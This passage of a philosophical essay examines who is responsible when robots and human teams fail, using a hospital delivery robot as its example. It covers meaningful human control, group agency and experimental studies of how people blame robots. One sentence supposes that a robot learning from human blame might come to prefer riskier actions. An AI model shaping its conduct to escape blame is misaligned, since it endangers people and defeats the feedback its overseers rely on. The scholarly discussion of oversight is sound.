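Hakli and Mäkelä say that some philosophers, including Christian Neuhäuser, assign the robot a share of the group's responsibility. They reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. This seems right. A child can be partly responsible because she has some of the understanding that responsibility requires, but something with none of it doesn't become partly responsible by joining a group. However, this doesn't refute Storrs-Fox, who holds the group responsible but not its AI members. An airline, for example, can be responsible for a crash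 even though its aircraft are not.

### If groups, why not robots?

A group has no brain of its own, and presumably no feelings beyond those of its members. So people who think a hospital can act for reasons can't deny that a robot can just because it lacks these things. This parity problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A group can act for reasons because of how it is organised, even though it has no mind of its own.
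2. A robot could be organised in the same way.
3. So a robot could act for reasons.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss a similar argument about blame by the philosopher David Copp. He considers cases where an organisation does something wrong but every member has an excuse or a justification. Since it seems implausible that nobody is to blame, Copp concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. But the same reasoning would apply to a robot whose makers and users all have excuses. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the only reason to accept the conclusion for organisations but not for robots might be that moral agency seems less plausible in robots to begin with.

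One can avoid the problem by denying that groups are responsible. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, the standard view is that groups, like robots and animals, are not. One can also accept the conclusion, as functionalists about the mind could. The most interesting reply is that the first premise is misleading, because a group relies on the minds of its members. Storrs-Fox gives this kind of reply in his account of how Boeing grasps moral matters.

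The vote with three conditions makes this reply harder to defend. Nobody in the team thinks the robot should deliver the blood, so if the team takes the considerations to count in favour of delivering it, it can't be because one of its members does. The nurse and the doctor may have judged this in advance, when they agreed to the rule. But the engineers who designed the robot's planner also agreed in advance to the planner's rule, and critics don't think this gives the robot any reasons.

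The two cases still differ because the nurse and the doctor are part of the team, while the engineers aren't part of the robot. If membership is what matters, we can count the engineers and the robot as a group that acts for reasons, but this supports the team proposal, not the claim that the robot acts for reasons by itself. The nurse and the doctor can also notice when following the rule is about to lead to something foolish, while the engineers may not be watching.

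The parity argument works well against those who think groups have reasons simply because they are organised in the right way. List and Pettit would find it hard to resist, since their own example of a simple agent is a robot. The argument doesn't work against someone who thinks a group needs members who understand what they are doing. Suppose AI systems replace Boeing's employees one by one, and the company carries on as before. If organisation is enough, nothing important changes when the last person leaves. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company would lose its grasp of moral matters at that point, unless the AI systems had such a grasp themselves.

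List compares groups with AI in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021). In a passage Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote, he says society should permit powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if there are structures to ensure "their fitness to be held responsible". He proposes a similar condition for AI systems, but allows that their legal representatives could be responsible instead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that nobody doubted that legal representatives are moral agents, and that having someone to hold responsible doesn't make a dangerous machine safer.

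List also warns that people may bear less responsibility, in total, for what an AI system does than a person would bear for doing the same thing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this is the wrong comparison. They argue that if a machine isn't a moral agent, we should compare it to a young child, and we don't think blame is missing when a young child breaks something. But if a hospital put a young child in charge of its blood supply, we would look for someone to blame. The comparison shows that the machine needn't be to blame, but not how much blame the people around it deserve.

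### Factors rather than agents

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives machines a moral role without calling them agents. He defines a moral factor as anything that helps determine a moral outcome or influences how someone behaves morally. A speed bump and a traffic officer are both moral factors because they make drivers slow down. A pothole that slows drivers down is also a moral factor, but an accidental one, since nobody put it there for that purpose.

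If the hospital wants the delivery robot to help people who have fallen, the robot is an intentional moral factor in getting help to the patient. It is also an accidental factor in making the blood late, like a slow lift or a badly written rota. Brey thinks we should study such arrangements as a whole to see which parts to add, move or remove, but he holds only people responsible for the results.

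He objects to calling artefacts agents because this hides an important difference between how we deal with artefacts and how we deal with people. We can only redesign or remove a speed bump, but we can argue with people, and we usually try this before using force. The difference is less sharp for a robot that changes its plan in response to a good objection. Brey suggests that some advanced systems might count as "quasi-moral agents", which can make moral decisions and perhaps explain them, but lack features such as free will.

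Brey accepts that we should choose concepts by their usefulness. A concept is good if it draws attention to important things without obscuring others. By this test, it may be useful to call a hospital an agent. A patient's family can argue with it by filing a formal complaint, and it can admit a mistake and change its policy even after everyone involved has left. But no one can argue with the nurse and the robot as a pair except by arguing with one of them, so it seems more accurate to describe the pair as an arrangement that includes a person.

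### Does blaming the team let people off?

Suppose the hospital apologises for the blood arriving late and pays compensation. A manager who ignored six complaints about the robot might be relieved, because everyone now blames the organisation. Blaming the team is a bad idea if it means we stop looking for people like her.

Philip Pettit has the opposite worry, that if we couldn't blame organisations, people could arrange for one to do harm without any individual being at fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that someone who sets up a system to escape blame is to blame for setting it up.

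They distinguish the people who operate an organisation or machine from those they call enablers, such as its designers, managers and regulators. In their example, a machine in a factory injures a worker because the safety officers failed to take certain precautions. The people running the factory that day have an excuse, but the safety officers don't. Similarly, the manager can't excuse herself by saying that the robot, or the team, caused the delay. Individuals don't become less blameworthy when the hospital accepts some of the blame, and Storrs-Fox also thinks that many individuals deserve blame for the infected blood scandal. In practice, though, they may escape blame because it is easier for a hospital to pay compensation than to find out who ignored the complaints.

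Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it can be done. They conclude that whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed.

This argument works against their definition, but not obviously against Sparrow's worry. Sparrow thinks someone *ought* to be responsible for deaths in war, and this could be true even if nobody is, just as a child ought to have a guardian even if she doesn't have one. So we could still object to weapons that leave nobody responsible, even if it wouldn't be fitting to blame anyone for what those weapons do.

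Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think *control gaps* are more important. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. A robot that can't tell an injured person from someone sitting on the floor may have one even if it never causes an accident. The hospital could try to build a robot that is a moral agent, which would have to act for reasons. But it could also give staff better control, add safety devices, or keep the robot out of busy corridors, none of which requires the robot to act for reasons.

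### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential account of what better control would involve. It adapts a theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for individual people in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

Fischer and Ravizza think that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that leads the person to act, or "mechanism", responds to reasons well enough and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that she ought to go outside to help an injured neighbour, but be unable to make herself do it. The mechanism that keeps her indoors doesn't respond to a strong reason, so she lacks guidance control. A brainwashed person also lacks guidance control if the mechanism isn't her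 own, even if it responds to reasons very well.

To make a mechanism your own, you have to take responsibility for it. This involves seeing, from evidence, that your choices affect the world and that other people may react morally to them. If you decide something important by tossing a coin, you have chosen to rely on a random process, and you can't blame the coin for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines. If the mechanism by which people act can include the devices they use, we can ask whether the people and devices together meet similar conditions. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, study a related case in which AI extends a single person's thinking, and say that this can strengthen her moral agency or undermine her autonomy. For a system that may involve many people, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions,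 both necessary for what they call meaningful human control:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly blame her, or react to her morally in other ways, for what it does.

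They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks whether someone is hurt only if it would detect this when it was true and wouldn't report it when it was false. A system can fail this test even if all its answers so far have been right. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in it. Its results were good, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

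The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the fallen patients in its training recordings all wore white gowns. The robot might pass the hospital's tests by reacting to white cloth, then stop for a pile of white linen and drive past a collapsed visitor in a dark coat.

A nurse might make up for this. If she sees the linen on her screen and sends the robot on within a few seconds, she and the robot together track the relevant reason, although the robot alone doesn't. But if she has forty robots to watch and sees the alert too late, the system doesn't respond properly to the surgical patient's need for blood. The hospital could also reserve a corridor for urgent deliveries so that the robot rarely met a patient, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't cope with cyclists.

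Tracing can fail even if several people are paying attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know an automated weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for using it, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the tracing condition isn't met. The same could happen if the manufacturer knew that the robot sometimes mistook linen for people but left safety to the hospital, while the nurse accepted responsibility for deliveries but thought the robot never made this mistake.

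Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier act or omission. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Van den Hoven thinks that pilots likewise have a duty to check beforehand that an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The nurse should check at the start of her shift that the robots' alerts are reaching her. If the software gives her no way to find out, its designers should explain why.

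Fischer and Ravizza's theory is difficult to extend from one person to many because it requires the *same* person to have the mechanism that responds to reasons and to take responsibility for it. In a hospital, the robot could track the surgeon's reasons while only an engineer at the manufacturer met the tracing condition. The system would then satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions, but neither the surgeon nor the engineer would meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement. It may be reasonable to hold the engineer responsible anyway, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory doesn't explain why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would need to add that the person who answers for the system must have enough influence over how it responds to reasons.

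### Whose reasons should the system track?

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. They might belong to the user, the designer or legislators. In the hospital, the nurse might want the robot to keep to its schedule, the surgeon might want the blood immediately, and the patient on the floor might want the robot to stay.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to make the condition more useful for designers of partly self-driving cars. As Veluwenkamp reports, they arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. A car might turn right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends to leave because she plans to go home early, so that she can sleep well and do her job properly. Her intention to leave the motorway is proximal, and her aim of doing her job properly is distal.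 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think the system should respond to both kinds of reason.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that these are mostly intentions, plans and goals, and that a person's intentions can conflict with the reasons she actually has. Suppose the fallen patient has broken his hip, but the nurse thinks he is just drunk and tells the robot to drive on. The robot should leave if it is meant to track her motivating reasons, but stay if it is meant to track the normative reasons.

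Veluwenkamp argues that an account of human control that builds on theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's should use normative reasons. Someone who acts under the influence of drugs or manipulation still acts on beliefs and desires, but isn't in control, because she doesn't recognise good reasons to do something else. If this is why she isn't responsible on those theories, the reasons they refer to must be normative.

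This seems right as an account of what it takes for a system to behave well, but less so as an account of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't follow the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, since there was no good reason for the attack. But the commander is clearly responsible, and she had exactly the control she wanted.

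The opposite case is also a problem. A delivery robot might track normative reasons perfectly and ignore the nurse whenever she is wrong. It would then be strange to say that she controlled it. Perhaps we want a system to do what there is good reason to do and also to let people direct it, and no single tracking condition can guarantee both.

Veluwenkamp also argues that the tracking condition can help us work out who is responsible only if different people have different reasons. Many consequentialists deny that they do, because they think everyone has the same reason to bring about the best results. If they are right, we can't work out from the robot's response to good reasons whether the nurse, the surgeon or the manufacturer controls it. A hospital could avoid some of this difficulty by looking at people's duties instead. The nurse has a duty to watch the alerts and the surgeon doesn't,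 even if both have the same reason to want the blood to arrive.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried to design a team that would stay under human control. They invited eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots had to search for victims, or for whoever might have caused the explosion. The robots had cameras and microphones but no weapons. They sometimes worked out of the soldiers' sight or lost their connection.

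Some of the soldiers said human control was important, but they didn't want to approve everything the robots did, because that would be too much work. Participants also said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they couldn't tell what it was doing. The study was small and meant to guide an early design, and people can feel in control when they aren't. But the soldiers described a real conflict. When a robot asks for approval more often, people have more chances to respond to reasons it has missed, but less time to think about each request.

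Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making more decisions in advance. For example, a soldier could decide before the mission that a surveillance drone must never fly low over civilians, instead of watching the drone and taking over when it finds them. People have more time to think beforehand but know less about what will happen. On this view, the best arrangement usually combines advance decisions with the ability to make late changes.

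They also propose that humans must make *all* the moral decisions and machines none, which is a stricter rule than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including safety and privacy, and accept that the line between making such a decision and carrying it out isn't sharp. A torpedo that hits the ship a crew aimed it at only carries out the crew's decision. It is harder to say this of a vessel that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat.

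By this definition, the delivery robot's choice between staying and leaving is a moral decision, so a person should make it. The nurse could make it each time, but van Diggelen and colleagues warn that someone given a decision without the time or information to make it well becomes a scapegoat for bad design. The hospital could instead decide in advance that the robot should wait for help to arrive unless theatre has marked the blood as urgent, in which case it should call for help and go. This would spare the nurse many alerts. But if the surgical patient starts to bleed after the robot has set out, the robot will still wait unless someone in theatre remembers to change the label.

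## How people explain and blame robots and mixed teams

Someone who saw the delivery robot stop beside the fallen patient would probably say that it stopped to help, without first working out whether robots can act for reasons. Psychologists have studied how people talk about such cases and whom they blame when a person and a machine fail together. Their experiments can show whether people ordinarily describe robots as acting for reasons, and whether they blame the team or its members, but not whether they are right to do so.

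### Explaining what a robot did

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the psychologist Bertram Malle's classification of how people explain behaviour. A *reason explanation* gives the beliefs, desires or values on which an agent acted, such as that a porter stopped because he saw someone on the floor. A *causal history* explanation gives the background that led to those reasons, such as the porter's kind upbringing. When people think behaviour was unintentional, they give a mere cause, such as that he tripped. The scheme is useful for studying robots because researchers can ask people to explain what a robot did and see whether they mention its reasons, instead of asking whether it has any.

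In "People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences" (2019), Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared how people explain human and robot behaviour. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, though at somewhat different rates. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite this experiment among the evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

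More recent research is consistent with this but suggests some limits. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that when people expected a robot to explain itself in human terms, the explanations mostly mentioned perceiving, wanting or thinking, and very few mentioned feeling or choosing. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, found that people also explain self-driving cars by their purposes. But someone can attribute a goal to a car, such as changing lanes to get past a lorry, without thinking that the car treated anything as a reason to change lanes.

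People may also prefer a mechanical explanation when they have one. *Human vs Humanoid* describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected descriptions of what a human or a humanlike robot was doing. They favoured mental-state descriptions for the human and mechanistic ones for the robot. They also responded faster to mental-state descriptions than to mechanistic ones when judging the human, but equally fast to both when judging the robot. So although people readily say a robot "wanted" something, they may not think this is the best explanation.

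The word "deliberately" can also be misleading. Zerka (2023) found that people read ambiguous accidents as intentional at least as often when a robot caused them as when a human did. She suggests that people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. If so, some people who call a robot's action intentional may mean that the robot did what its programmers intended. The programmers' reasons would then explain the action, and the robot might have no reasons of its own.

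### The robot that polluted the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared how people judge a person, a company and a robot that do the same thing. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The story also stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and it ended either with a dry season in which many people became seriously ill, or with heavy rain that diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

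This made twelve versions, and 513 participants in the United States each read one. They rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis had polluted the water intentionally, but they don't report the results for that question.

Whether Jarvis knew affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Setting aside the variation that the other factors explained, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4%. People blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. The type of agent made no detectable difference overall to how wrong people thought the action was. They ascribed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three, though on average they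 didn't think any of them wanted the pollution.

The similar knowledge ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the story said "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". Participants who agreed that the robot knew may just have been accepting what they had read, as readers of a fable accept that a fox can talk. The blame ratings are more informative, since the story didn't say how much blame anyone deserved. They suggest that people who accept that a robot knew about a danger blame it much as they would a person.

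In one surprising exception, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*. A bad outcome tended to increase blame for the employee and the company, at least when they hadn't known about the pollution. When the robot knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants also rated its knowledge lower than the employee's.

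Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people want to avoid a responsibility gap. When many people are ill, finding a human who is really responsible seems important, so participants are reluctant to blame the robot. When nobody is ill, less is at stake and they blame the robot freely. Another possibility is that people use blame to teach a lesson. After a lucky escape, they may blame the robot so that it learns to be more careful, but after a disaster they look for the human whose behaviour they need to change.

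The effect needs replicating. Each version of the story had only about 43 participants, and when the robot knew about the pollution, the drop in blame after a bad outcome was barely statistically significant. The evidence was clearer for the broader finding that outcomes affected blame for robots differently from blame for people and companies.

If the effect is real, it is a reason not to treat these judgements as evidence about a robot's mind. Whether it rained later in the season can't affect what Jarvis knew when it spread the fertiliser. If people think the robot knew less when the season was dry, they may be adjusting their view of its knowledge to fit their view of who is to blame. Stuart and Kneer also warn that a robot that learned from people's blame could learn to prefer riskier actions, because people would blame it less when those actions did more harm.

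Other experiments have found larger differences in how people judge humans and robots. In "Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?" (2015), Malle and colleagues asked about a runaway mine train that would kill four people unless a human or robot diverted it towards one person. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than the human, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. This resembles the view of Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that robots should bring about the best results even if different rules apply to people. But most participants presumably didn't base their judgments on the idea that robots aren't agents, since they blamed the robot.

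Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz later studied a military decision about a lethal strike. According to Stuart and Kneer, people blamed robots more than humans for some harmful decisions, possibly because they didn't accept the same justifications from robots. For example, a pilot who launches a strike can appeal to her place in a chain of command, but people may not think a machine has such a place. If so, the difference is in which reasons people think can justify an agent, not in whether they think it has reasons.

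### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Jarvis acts alone, so the fertiliser story can't show how people divide blame within a team. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and several colleagues (2020) asked about cars that a human and a machine control together. One drives, and the other monitors and can take over. In every story the car kills a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100.

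In some stories, only the second driver makes a mistake, by steering a car that was on a safe course into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed that driver. In the first study, the second driver's ratings were about 64 points higher than the other's, and whether the second driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories both drivers make a mistake, because the first fails to avoid the pedestrian and the second fails to step in. In these stories people rated the human higher than the machine in all five studies, though by very different amounts.

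| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | How much higher the human's rating was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories with a clear mistake | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories with a clear mistake | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | A story that looked like a news report | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, matched to the US population | A story that looked like a news report | 2.6 points |

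The last study is the best guide to what the American public thinks, and it found only a small difference in blame, 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. With 2,000 participants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but few people would notice it. The result suggests that people tend to blame the human more, but not that they excuse the machine.

In the first two studies, the gap seems to arise because people rate the machine lower when a human shares control. When machines filled both roles in the first study, each received an average rating of 68. A machine that did exactly the same driving with a human as the backup averaged 57, and a machine backing up a human driver averaged 53.

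These numbers measure several things at once. The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of who *caused* the death, and people can think a machine caused a death without blaming it, as they might with a forest fire. Awad and colleagues also combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer, which were similar. A participant who gave the car 57 may have had its designers in mind. If so, the result fits Nyholm's view that people share responsibility for what the car does better than it fits the idea that the car is responsible.

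Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the driver and the car make mistakes, and that governments may need to set safety standards themselves. The jury in the Key Largo case did find the driver more at fault than Tesla, but it may just have been responding to the evidence of his carelessness. The punitive damages against Tesla also suggest that a company can face considerable pressure even when it receives the smaller share of the fault.

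### Working with a robot

Unlike readers of a story, members of a team may want to avoid blame themselves. In "Whose Job Is It Anyway?" (2004), Pamela Hinds, Teresa Roberts and Hank Jones had each participant do a sorting and assembly task with a person, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. They introduced this partner as the participant's subordinate, equal or supervisor. Participants kept more responsibility for the task when they worked with the machinelike robot than with the humanlike one, especially when the machinelike robot was their subordinate.

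In "Who Should I Blame?" (2006), Taemie Kim and Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and the blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained what it was doing, people blamed the other participants less, but they didn't blame the robot any less.

This gives the hospital a reason to be careful about how it presents the robot. If staff come to see the robot as a colleague who can look after itself, the nurse may feel less responsible for checking its alerts, although her duties haven't changed. She may also blame the robot for a failure of the alarm. A humanlike face or a friendly voice could then weaken the human supervision that Nyholm's account relies on.

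Van der Woerdt and Haselager report in *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019) that people attribute more agency to a robot, and somewhat more responsibility, when it seems to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. We make the same distinction when we blame colleagues. It isn't clear that a robot can be lazy, though, and engineers could probably make one look lazy by changing how it moves.

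These experiments asked people about blame for the human, the robot or car, the manufacturer and the other participants separately, but not for the team as a whole. Jarvis Ltd. shows that people are willing to blame an organisation about as much as a person, which fits Storrs-Fox's view that groups can be culpable, but the story didn't mention any machines among the organisation's members. Stuart and Kneer propose comparing groups made up of humans, of AI systems and of both. Until someone does this, there is better evidence that people divide blame among the members of a mixed team than that they blame the team itself.

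These blame experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people's attitudes may have changed since they started talking to machines every day. In "Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models" (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans and found that about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience. People who used it more tended to ascribe more experience to it. Ascribing experience to such systems might lead people to blame them more, but people can believe something has experiences without thinking it is responsible for anything, as most do about dogs.

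People might blame a robot more or less if it can apologise and explain itself. Its explanation might convince them that it understood what it was doing, and so deserves more blame, or that it had a good excuse. The experiments with Jarvis and the cars can't settle this, because neither the robot nor the cars could respond to criticism.

### Do people mean it?

People who ascribe beliefs to robots may not think those beliefs are real. Datteri (2025) makes this point about Dennett's intentional stance in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, and notes that few experiments explicitly set out to study whether people believe robots have minds.

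Stuart and Kneer tested whether people are speaking only figuratively when they say a robot "knew" something. They asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. If people used "knew" only loosely for the robot, we would expect them to prefer the quotation marks or the more cautious "had information". But their preferences among the four phrases didn't differ detectably between the robot, the employee and the company.

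This is some evidence that people weren't speaking in metaphors, but it doesn't rule out pretence. According to Stanford University (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer think that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character. Someone looking at Michelangelo's David knows that it is marble and also sees a man preparing to fight Goliath. In the same way, people can know that a robot consists of wires and sensors and still treat it as a character. We don't put quotation marks around "believed" when we say that Othello believed Desdemona was unfaithful, even though we know he is fictional. Participants who were imagining Jarvis as a character would have had no reason to use quotation marks either.

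The mental states people ascribe to a robot can correlate with how they treat it, whether or not they mean the ascriptions literally. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone distracted a humanoid robot called Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to another. About 19% explained Pepper's next action by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Bratman's account of shared intention requires partners to have this kind of belief about each other's minds. Thellman and de Graaf think robots like Pepper mostly lack such beliefs, so these participants were probably wrong. The same participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task. This doesn't show that ascribing the belief changed how they bargained, since people who ascribe more to robots may also bargain differently for other reasons.

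Datteri (2026) adds that to understand how people will act around a robot, we need to know both which mental states they ascribe to it and whether they expect those states to guide its behaviour rationally. A pedestrian might think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her and still not step into the road, because she doubts that it will act on that desire. This expectation is a useful test of whether people treat a robot as acting for reasons, because if they ascribed beliefs and desires to it but didn't expect it to act on them, their talk of its reasons would mean very little.

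### Can blaming a robot make it blameworthy?

Some philosophers think that responsibility is partly a product of our practices, which would make these experiments more important. Stuart and Kneer say that blame is basically a social phenomenon, and that if people widely blame machines, this will eventually matter morally and legally, even if it starts as a mistake. One could try to turn this into an argument:

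1. Whether something is responsible depends on whether people hold things like it responsible.
2. People increasingly hold robots responsible.
3. So robots are becoming responsible.

Medieval courts tried and executed pigs for killing children. This was an established practice with prosecutors and verdicts, but it didn't make the pigs responsible. So the first premise is false if it means that whatever people blame is blameworthy.

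People also ascribe intentions very easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a flap that opened like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from each other. Harris (2020) found that people who watched similar moving shapes ascribed more human qualities to them when explaining harm than when explaining help. If the same is true of robots, people will be most inclined to see a robot as having reasons when they are trying to explain why it hurt someone.

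Defenders of the social view can reply that people don't resent the triangles. Heider and Simmel's students would presumably have agreed that the triangles wanted nothing, whereas people might go on blaming a robot after learning how it works. The practices of resentment and blame that Strawson describes also include ways of correcting mistakes. For example, we stop resenting a man who trod on our hand when we learn that someone pushed him. The first premise is more plausible if it is about whom we would hold responsible after such corrections.

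But then the experiments don't establish the second premise, because participants only read a few sentences about Jarvis and gave a rating, with no chance to correct it. To correct it, they would have to ask what kind of thing Jarvis was, whether it could have recognised the danger as a reason to stop, and whether it could have acted on that reason. A norm-compliance view like Gogoshin's would replace some of these questions with ones about how reliably the robot follows moral norms. Both views require evidence about the robot itself, which a survey of people's opinions can't provide.

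Mistaken blame still has effects. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes "moral crumple zones", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the blood arrives late and people blame the nurse because she is the nearest human, she may lose her job even though she had forty robots to watch. The hospital would then have less reason to give the next nurse fewer robots.
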